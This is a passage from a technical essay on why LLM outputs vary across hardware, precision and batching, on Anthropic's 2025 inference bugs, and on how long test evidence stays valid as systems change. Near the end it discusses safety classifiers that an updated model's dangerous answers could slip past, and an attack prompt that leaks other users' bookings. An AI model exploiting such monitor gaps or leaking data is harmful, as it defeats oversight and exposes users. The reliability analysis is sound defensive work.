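| fp16 | 10 | about 0.016 | 20.031 | 20.047 |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.125 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Suppose the airline's assistant gives "Yes" a score of 20.03 and "No" a score of 20.05, and the airline has set the temperature to zero, so the software always picks the highest score. In fp32 the passenger gets "No". In bf16 the scores tie, so the software uses a fixed rule, such as picking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, and the passenger could get "Yes".

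Such ties are common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware in bf16 and in fp16, always choosing the top token. Across six models with up to 7 billion weights, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. In one test of 100 prompts, 59 diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in bf16. When the outputs matched, the top token was typically almost six points ahead, far too much for rounding to change the choice.

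One changed token can alter the rest of an answer, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a change. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one change.

### The effect of other people's requests

Running a model mostly means multiplying matrices, where each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A *kernel*, a small program that performs one such operation, divides the work among a chip's cores. When there are many requests to process, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When there are few, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of addition.

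*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order of addition can change a result, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bf16. A core that starts from 1.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time gets 1.0, because each is too small to change the rounded total. If another core adds the small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Real kernels usually keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it.

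Serving engines group requests into batches whose size depends on traffic, so the answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is the main reason commercial models give varying answers at temperature zero. For a fixed batch, the kernels that run a language model add numbers in a fixed order, and Thinking Machines Lab points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical bits each time. This is evidence against the more common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues also give, that answers vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

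To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and the company didn't report whether any of the later differences made an answer worse.

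The company then replaced the kernels with *batch-invariant* ones, which add each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for the company's explanation, because the GPU was still running its cores in parallel.

The remedy slows inference because the kernel can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after one of them was improved, which is still about 60% longer than standard vLLM. Matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of its speed, and the company had done little optimisation, so a mature version should be faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, another open-source serving engine, now offers deterministic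 inference built on this work.

Batching can also affect answers for reasons unrelated to rounding. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, which can have limited capacity. The parts a token reaches can therefore depend on which other users' tokens are in the batch, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*.

### How much accuracy changes

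To test whether accuracy changes as well as wording, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

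The nine-point variation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. Thirty coin tosses would show about the same spread. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. When Yuan and colleagues switched to random sampling and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the variation fell to about 0.4 points. This suggests that rounding mostly changes which questions a model gets right in a given run and has little effect on its average accuracy.

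A person who asks a question only once can't rely on the average, though. Du and colleagues found that for 19% of school-level mathematics problems, switching between bf16 and fp16 changed whether a small Qwen model got the right final answer. Only 26.2% of the programs it wrote matched token for token, but they passed or failed the same tests 97.6% of the time, presumably because different code can do the same job. Both studies used small models, so their figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

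Running everything in fp32 nearly removes the problem, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. They propose storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses about a third less memory than full fp32. Du and colleagues instead recompute only the model's last step in fp32, and only when the top two scores are nearly tied. This added less than 4% to response time and raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit vanished at batches of eight or more, so the method is poorly suited to a busy service.

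### Quantization

*Quantization* means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so a weight of 0.34 might be rounded to 0.3. Unlike the error from a change in the order of addition, this error in the weight is the same for every request, so averaging over many answers doesn't cancel its effect, and the model can become worse overall.

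Evidence from commercial services suggests that the same model sometimes behaves differently on different hardware and software. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial offerings of the same open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The six that used an 8-bit format or a fast "turbo" version scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test than the 13 that used the 16-bit format bf16, and 9 points lower on the harder AIME 2025. There was no gap on general-knowledge checks. The paper's introduction gives the largest AIME difference between any two offerings as 12.5 points, but the accuracies it reports range from 41.5% to 51.0%, a difference of 9.5 points.

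The comparison can't prove that the 8-bit format caused the whole drop, because the providers may have differed in other ways. The researchers also have ties to a company, OpenMesh AI. But one would expect coarser numbers to cause a consistent gap on mathematics, since a single wrong step can spoil a long calculation.

Customers don't always know which version of a model they are getting. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that some providers may serve lower-precision versions without saying so, and that the site's operators can't always check. Lower precision is only one possible cause of differences between providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which the tool calls from some vendors' copies of the model were only 61% to 72% similar to those from a reference version.

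### Chips that give wrong results

All of this assumes that the hardware works. In *silent data corruption*, a faulty chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. When a single bit is wrong, how much the result changes depends on which bit it is. Flipping the last bit of the bf16 number 20.0 changes it to 20.125, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to practically zero.

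Memory chips often use error-correcting codes, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that silent corruption bypasses them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that the problem is becoming more common as manufacturers shrink transistors and build more complex chips. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cause in large training runs is usually a hidden defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long wear. A chip can therefore pass its tests on arrival and later start to miscalculate, even if no one has updated anything.

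*TrainSDC* (2026) cites the best-known estimate of frequency, from Google's Gemini team, which expects such an event to affect training every one to two weeks. That rate applies to a very large training run, in which an error can spread into the weights and stay there. In a deployed service, a defective chip affects the requests it handles. This limits the damage but makes the fault harder to find, because most users' requests will never reach that machine.

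### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims for *numerical equivalence*, meaning that a model gives the same results, within a stated tolerance, on different chips and compilers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company fell short of this for several weeks.

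On 5 August, a routing error at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a new version that could read up to a million tokens at once. Users on these servers got worse answers, and the postmortem doesn't explain why. On 29 August, engineers made a routine, unrelated change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its machines. This sent more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

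About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small error rate can affect many users when each sends many requests. At 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Claude's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users had a much worse experience than others. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on the 18th.

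Anthropic also misconfigured its TPU servers on 25 August. The new setting was meant to improve speed, but it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belonged in the context. Some people who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

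The compiler bug took the longest to understand. It started with a repair in December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case without knowing the cause.

A mismatch in numerical precision meant that two operations in Claude could disagree about which next token was most probable. Claude computed the probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, and the XLA compiler was allowed to convert some operations to fp32 to save time. In a simplified example, one operation finds in fp32 that the highest score is 20.05, and another keeps only tokens that reach this maximum. If the second operation reads the scores in bf16, the best token's score is rounded to 20.0 and the operation discards that token.

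By August 2025, engineers had traced the problem to this conversion, which was the compiler's documented behaviour. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and deployed the new version in late August (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th). Because they believed they had fixed the cause, they also removed the December workaround.

But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, and users began to see its effects once the workaround was gone. Claude used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly across many chips. This operation is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could lose the best token.

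This bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were turned on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug, and later for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

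Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved some other calculations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. Exact top-k had once been too slow, but engineers found during the investigation that it no longer was. The fix also changed behaviour slightly. Anthropic warned that tokens near the sampling cut-off might now fall on the other side of it, so a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

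Removing the workaround was reasonable given what the engineers knew, because they had found and fixed a real cause. They had no sign of a second fault because the workaround had suppressed the symptoms of both. The same can happen whenever a team patches a symptom before finding its cause. Anthropic's routine evaluations also missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

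InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* collected reactions from other engineers. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running on three types of chip is worth the slower development and worse customer experience. Anthropic says it needs them for capacity and geographic reach. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. A simple test of top-k might well have missed the bug, because it depended so much on surrounding conditions. A test that compared approximate with exact results at every batch size in use would have had a better chance of catching it.

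OpenAI had a milder version of this problem a few weeks later, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team tested each type of hardware separately, found slight performance problems on some older machines and removed them. The team also found a bug in the sampling code that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. This symptom closely resembled Anthropic's Thai greetings but had a different cause. The team found no single large fault that would explain the complaints.

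### Exact reproduction or a tolerance

An operator can look for such faults by running the same request twice and comparing the results. The strictest standard is *bitwise reproducibility*, which requires every bit to match, so even a tiny difference means that something has changed or broken. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* used this standard to study defective machines from a real fleet. It fixed the software so that healthy machines always produced identical results, and any difference therefore indicated a hardware fault. An exact comparison could also have exposed Anthropic's top-k bug, since the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, but only if batch-invariant kernels had first removed the ordinary variation.

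Exact matching, however, works only while the model, software and type of chip stay the same, so Anthropic can't use it to check whether a TPU and a GPU are equivalent. It also detects changes, not errors, so a harmless driver upgrade may fail the check by altering almost every result, and a wrongly configured server can pass by giving the same bad answer every time. Exact matching also requires accepting either the loss of speed that Thinking Machines Lab measured or the doubled memory use of fp32.

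A tolerance-based standard accepts small differences and flags large ones. Karvonen and colleagues built such a check, called DiFR. The provider and a checker use the same random seed, so their sampling code should make the same choices, and more than 98% of tokens do match. Where they differ, the checker measures how much lower the provider's token scored than the one the checker would have chosen. In the airline example at temperature zero, answering "Yes" at 20.03 instead of "No" at 20.05 is a gap of 0.02, which rounding can explain. Answering with a Thai greeting that scored 3 would produce a gap of about 17.

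The check averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range found on setups known to be sound. It detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It can also compare different kinds of chip. It adds no work for the provider, although somebody has to run the trusted copy.

A wide tolerance lets small faults through. When Karvonen and colleagues counted several hardware set-ups as acceptable, the standard version of the check could no longer reliably detect two faults in one Qwen model: a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Other ways of combining the scores recovered much of the lost sensitivity. The researchers also had to decide what counted as sound. They excluded one widely used software library because it differed from vLLM by about as much as a mild form of quantization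 did.

Thinking Machines Lab objects to tolerances for a related reason. When a test fails by a small amount, engineers are tempted to loosen the limit, which may hide a real bug. In the company's reinforcement learning example, small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them made the model's reward collapse partway through training. This shows that small differences can matter. Making the two match exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

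A provider with several kinds of chip can use exact comparison within each kind and a tolerance between them. Karvonen and colleagues found that a checker using the same GPU type and software as the provider reliably caught even the smallest faults, which supports keeping comparisons as close as possible. To do this, the provider has to maintain a trusted reference for every combination of chip and engine it runs, and recheck it whenever either changes.

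## How long test evidence stays valid in a system that keeps changing

A provider that keeps a trusted reference for each combination of chip and engine can find out whether its answers have changed. Whether the answers were good enough to begin with is a separate matter. The evidence for that comes from tests, often of configurations that are no longer in service. Written out, the worry is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

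1. A test result is evidence about the configuration that produced it.
2. A change to one layer may alter any behaviour of the system.
3. Full testing of a configuration takes longer than the interval between changes.
4. So nobody has ever fully tested the configuration in service.

Cursor is an extreme case, releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that rate, testers who spend three days on one checkpoint finish 14 versions behind, and the same thing happens if they then test the newest one.

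The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. How plausible the premises are depends on what "fully tested" means. An airline can find out in an afternoon whether its assistant answers about 88% of questions correctly, but it could take years to find out whether the assistant will ever cancel a stranger's booking.

### The number of tests a claim needs

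If a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and failures are independent, the chance that it passes all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that chance is 5% and the system passes them all. Then either its failure rate is below *p* or the result had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

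A claim that fewer than one request in 100 fails therefore needs about 300 failure-free trials, and a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 fails needs about 30,000. If one trial fails, the second total rises to about 47,000. Developers will usually fix the fault, though, which creates a new configuration and, if premise 1 is right, resets the count to zero.

If each trial lasts ten seconds and the provider runs 100 at once, 30,000 trials take 50 minutes, well within the five hours between Cursor's releases. Premise 3 is then false for a claim of this size, as long as a program can tell success from failure. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, the judging alone takes 1,000 hours. Running trials side by side also doesn't shorten any single trial, so an agent with an eight-hour task can't finish even one between releases.

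The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent. The airline might write 300 questions and have a language model paraphrase each one 100 times. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out what a sceptical assessor can conclude without assuming independence. As successful trials accumulate, the sceptic's confidence at first nearly matches the usual calculation, then grows more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. One explanation is that a very long run of successes can start to suggest that the tests repeat one another. This is the worst case, but it is a good reason to distrust a huge test count from a narrow set of prompts.

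### Very rare failures

Two papers from 1993 explain how hard it is to verify very low failure rates by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers flight software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Software at that limit would fail on average once every 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

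Testing would still take too long if developers repaired faults as they found them. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for slow systems that can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Some AI services partly qualify. An airline assistant that gets 1,000 questions a day could be tested on a year's worth in about ten hours, if each question takes ten seconds and 100 run at once. A flight controller doesn't have this advantage because it handles ten or more inputs a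 second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the failure rate is constant and the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a system with a clean record of length *t*₀ will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

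After 30 days without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 30 without one. Its chance of avoiding failure is 95% or better only for about the next day and a half. If updates arrive every ten days and each one resets the count of failure-free days to zero, we can never be 95% confident of avoiding failure for much more than the next half day.

An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the system can conclude more, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants a median of a million hours to the next failure but can test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing. Littlewood and Strigini also report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never let an assessor assume a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical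 software, the level that 30,000 failure-free trials would support.

Their paper also supports premise 2 for conventional software. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards. In some large systems, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

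For failure rates this low, though, freezing the system wouldn't help much, because nobody could finish the testing within its working life. For high failure rates, retesting after every change takes little effort. Frequent change mainly weakens evidence about the rates in between. Suppose the airline's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and staff notice every failure. A year without failures under one configuration supports a failure rate below about one in 1.2 million. If the configuration changes every week, each configuration's failure-free record supports only a rate below about one in 23,000. If it changes every five hours, that limit rises to about one in 700.

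### Combinations of versions

The arithmetic so far applies to a single configuration. A stack with eight layers and three versions of each layer in use has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations. Testing each one 30,000 times would take almost 200 million trials.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number of configurations to test by covering every pair of versions from different layers at least once. There are 28 pairs of layers, each with nine combinations of versions, for a total of 252 version pairs. Each configuration covers 28 of them, so at least nine configurations are necessary, and about fifteen are enough. These tests would expose a new engine that crashes with an old driver, whatever the versions of the other six layers.

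Pairwise testing could miss a fault that needs three conditions, such as vLLM's regression with gpt-oss on Blackwell chips. Eight layers with three versions each give 1,512 combinations of three versions from different layers, and fifteen configurations can contain at most 840 of them. Pairwise testing also provides little evidence about rare failures. If testers try 100 prompts on a configuration, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing.

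An operator that permits only five of the 6,561 configurations can test those five thoroughly, and many teams lock their package versions partly for this reason. The benefit lasts until the next version arrives. A fourth version of one layer adds 21 new pairs, which take at least three more configurations to cover.

Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, and the chances are independent, then the chance that 100 changes introduce at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A system that changes every ten days goes through 100 changes in less than three years, and one that changes every five hours does so in about three weeks.

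The 1% is an assumption, but a team would need a good record to claim anything lower. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a method and then sees it succeed in all *n* trials. The expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 98 clean releases in a row, the next one therefore has an expected 99% chance of being clean. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one bad release in the next 100 is about 50%. This is lower than 63% because the team's true fault rate may be well below 1%.

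The faults may also not be independent because they all get through the same gap in the test suite. They would then tend to arrive together, which makes a fault-free run more likely but a bad period worse. The 63% also counts faults introduced, including any that a later change happens to remove.

### Carrying evidence to a new version

Premise 1 is strictly true, but it doesn't imply that old evidence becomes worthless after a change. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, comes close to treating it as worthless, since it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore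 still relevant, but less so than before.

The method requires a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. In a simplified example, an airline's assistant fails on either one request in 10,000 (good) or one in 1,000 (bad), and the airline starts out 80% sure that it is good. After 5,000 requests without a failure, the airline can be 99.7% sure. The assistant is then updated. From experience with similar updates, the airline estimates a 90% chance that the failure rate is unchanged and a 10% chance that the update made the assistant bad. Its confidence that the new version is good is therefore 0.9 × 99.7%, or about 90%.

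More evidence about the old version could not raise this figure above 90%, because the remaining doubt is about the update, and only trials of the new version can reduce it. To become 99% sure, the airline needs about 2,700 clean requests on the new version. Without the record of 5,000 requests on the old version, it would need about 3,600.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use a more cautious method and find that old evidence replaces a similar proportion of new testing. They ask the assessor for a few constraints instead of a complete set of prior probabilities, and report the lowest confidence consistent with those constraints. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios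 then replace about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving helps less and less.

In this example the software stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. An update would be harder to handle because weather and traffic statistics can support the belief that summer driving is easier, but no comparable statistics exist for a new set of weights. Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a bug fix makes things worse from how often fixes in similar circumstances have done so. They are also wary of trusting a new version because a better development process produced it, since even a good process sometimes produces a poor system. A better average score doesn't guarantee a better system either, as Wu and colleagues found with their depth model.

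Some changes justify much more confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. If engineers add an independent safety device that can only stop dangerous actions, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Salako and colleagues would be very confident in such a case, although they note that added safety equipment has occasionally made systems less safe.

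Past operation can also support a more limited claim about the future. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million times, whereas an aircraft type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those test flights can't support a claim about the type's whole lifetime, but they may support one about the first six months of a small fleet if there is already good reason to think the software is free of faults. If those six months pass safely, they support a claim about the next six months with more aircraft.

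Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method for self-driving cars. They calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the risk of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, and this distance grows as the fleet drives safely. Justified confidence in a car's safety at the start can greatly reduce the driving needed as evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than the average American driver, who is involved in about one death per 100 million miles, takes 275 million miles without a death. It takes 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than the average driver.

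The method assumes that accidents on different trips are independent, that every trip has the same probability of an accident, and that past trips represent future ones. An update to the driving software may change that probability, so the horizon for the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. To carry confidence across the update, the operator would have to add and justify a "no worse" claim of the kind Salako and colleagues describe.

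Such justifications can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which a thorough safety assessment before operation proved wrong. The aircraft was a new version of a type that had been in service for decades.

### Finding out what a change can reach

Premise 2 is too strong for many changes. *Change impact analysis* means working out which parts of a system a change can affect, so testers can concentrate on those. In an AI system, it works well for some layers and hardly at all for others.

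Suppose the airline rewrites its baggage policy. It can rerun the document search for last month's questions, which takes little compute, and see which ones now retrieve different passages. If 2% do, the model receives exactly the same prompt as before for the other 98%, and the evidence about those answers is still valid. The airline has to rerun the search for every question, including those unrelated to baggage, because the new text might displace another document in the results. This shortcut doesn't work for a new system prompt or new weights, because every request uses them.

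To test an upgrade to a driver or serving engine, operators can compare the old and new configurations' outputs. If both configurations use batch-invariant kernels and give identical answers to 30,000 randomly chosen requests, the 3/*p* rule implies with 95% confidence that the upgrade changes fewer than one answer in 10,000. Nobody has to judge whether the answers are right. If earlier tests showed with 95% confidence that the old configuration failed on fewer than one request in 10,000, the new one fails on fewer than two in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. The comparison doesn't help after retraining, because almost every answer will differ in some way.

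The usual answer to premise 3 is a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that a new version must pass before release. A suite of 500 tests may run in minutes. If the 500 were a random sample of real requests, a perfect score would support a failure rate below 0.6%. But most suites are far from random, because engineers fill them with past failures and behaviours they care about. They are therefore good at catching old faults that come back, but they leave the overall failure rate unknown.

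### Proofs and monitors

A formal proof can cover every input at once, which no number of tests can do. In a *modular proof*, engineers prove each component correct while assuming only a stated contract about its neighbours. When a component changes, they redo its proof and check that it still meets its contract. If it does, the other proofs remain valid. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that this kind of verification is only practical for systems designed for it, and they ask for few interacting components and simple interactions.

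A large language model doesn't meet that description, but the code around it might. Suppose the airline's harness rejects any refund above 50,000 cents, and an engineer proves that no model output can get past this check. The proof doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model, so it remains valid for any future set of weights.

The guarantee would fail if the booking system changed to read the same numbers as euros. The harness would still work exactly as proved, but it would allow refunds of €50,000. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as the more fundamental weakness of proofs, which apply to a description of a product and its surroundings and can't guarantee that the description is accurate. A proof about the source code alone would likewise have missed the compiler error behind Anthropic's faulty top-k operation.

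Recent work on machines that act in the physical world tries to avoid having to prove the AI model itself safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vehicles and drones using large general-purpose models have a monitor that watches the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller that takes over if the learned one is about to break a safety rule. Contracts state what each learned component may assume and what it should deliver. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to keep these contracts under version control and revise them when the model, its training data or its operating conditions change.

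For example, engineers might prove that a car's planner never hits a pedestrian as long as the vision model locates people to within half a metre. If they replace the vision model, the proof is still valid, but they have to check its assumption again by measuring the new model's errors. If large errors are rare, the 3/*p* rule applies again. The modular design still saves work, because the engineers only have to test one component for one property. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, so how much work this would save in practice is still unknown.

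He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, doubt that anyone can prove a complex robot or self-driving car safe in every situation. They propose to prove that its average risk is below a threshold. They write the risk as

E over *P*(*x*; *φ*, *π*) of *f*(*x*),

where *x* is a scenario, *φ* describes how the system behaves, *π* describes its environment, and *f*(*x*) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. An update changes *φ*. It can change which scenarios occur, for example if a more cautious car provokes more drivers into overtaking it, and it can change how each scenario ends. A bound proved for the old *φ* therefore doesn't cover the new one without a further argument. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues mention a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per item, so demonstrating it again by plain testing would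 take 30,000 items without a failure.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the results of actions, so that a robot can compare plans before acting. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy can't establish safety, so a more accurate world model isn't necessarily a safe upgrade. A planner searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to find cases where the predictions are too optimistic. The survey also notes that errors can persist through updates. A robot that learned its habits in a world model's simulations may keep the biases of those simulations even when it no longer consults the model. Replacing the world model with a more accurate one would then leave the robot's bad habits in place.

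Runtime monitoring may make it acceptable that nobody has fully tested the current configuration, if a monitor will catch its failures. This is convincing for the refund limit, where the monitor only has to compare two numbers. Bishop and colleagues are more sceptical about monitors for self-driving cars, because hazards can be hard to recognise and because nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular car it monitors.

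Chatbots have the same problem. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests, and a safety classifier misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, so a dangerous answer reaches a user once in a million requests. After an update, the model may write dangerous answers no more often than before, but in a style the classifier doesn't recognise. Dangerous answers could then reach users in up to one request in 1,000. The classifier's old test results would not show this increase.

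In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program and its backup each failed once in 100,000 hours and failed together once in ten million, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took that as proof of independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

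### Which claims survive which changes

| Change | Average quality | Rare catastrophic behaviour | Formally proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| New driver or engine, with identical answers in a large comparison | Survives | Survives down to the rate that the comparison can detect | Survives if the proof doesn't depend on that layer |
| New document in the index | Survives, except for questions that now retrieve different text | Same as for average quality | Survives unless the proof relies on the documents |
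| New weights | Needs a new sample | Mostly lapses; old evidence counts only through a justified "no worse" claim | Survives if the proof allows the model any output |
| New users or operating conditions | Needs a new sample | Lapses if the new conditions may be more dangerous | Survives while its assumptions about the surroundings hold |

Claims about average quality go out of date easily, but retesting them takes little work. If an assistant is right 88% of the time, grading 1,000 answers is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points. An operator can do this after every monthly or even weekly model change, though probably not every five hours if people do the grading.

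Claims about rare catastrophes are the hardest to keep valid, and even an upgrade that seems to change nothing can weaken them. If 30,000 answers are identical before and after an upgrade, the upgrade could still affect one request in a million. An operator who had supported a claim of fewer than one catastrophe per million requests with three million catastrophe-free requests would therefore need three million matching answers to keep that claim.

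The last row of the table applies to frozen systems too. A provider might pin every layer and collect millions of clean requests from ordinary passengers. If someone then publishes a prompt that tricks the assistant into revealing other people's bookings, attackers will send requests of a kind the sample barely included. The provider's record would still describe ordinary passengers accurately, but it would not predict the failure rate under attack.

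## Why regressions get past testing

An operator can test every new version and still miss a regression. The drop in quality may be smaller than the noise in the test, or it may affect something the test suite doesn't cover. A fault may also affect too few requests to noticeably change the average score. Test builds can differ from the version the public uses, and when several changes overlap, their effects are hard to tell apart. Anthropic ran into all of these problems in March and April 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse.

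### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an update lowers the accuracy of the airline's assistant from 80% to 77%, and the airline tests each version on a separate random set of questions. The number of independent questions needed per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

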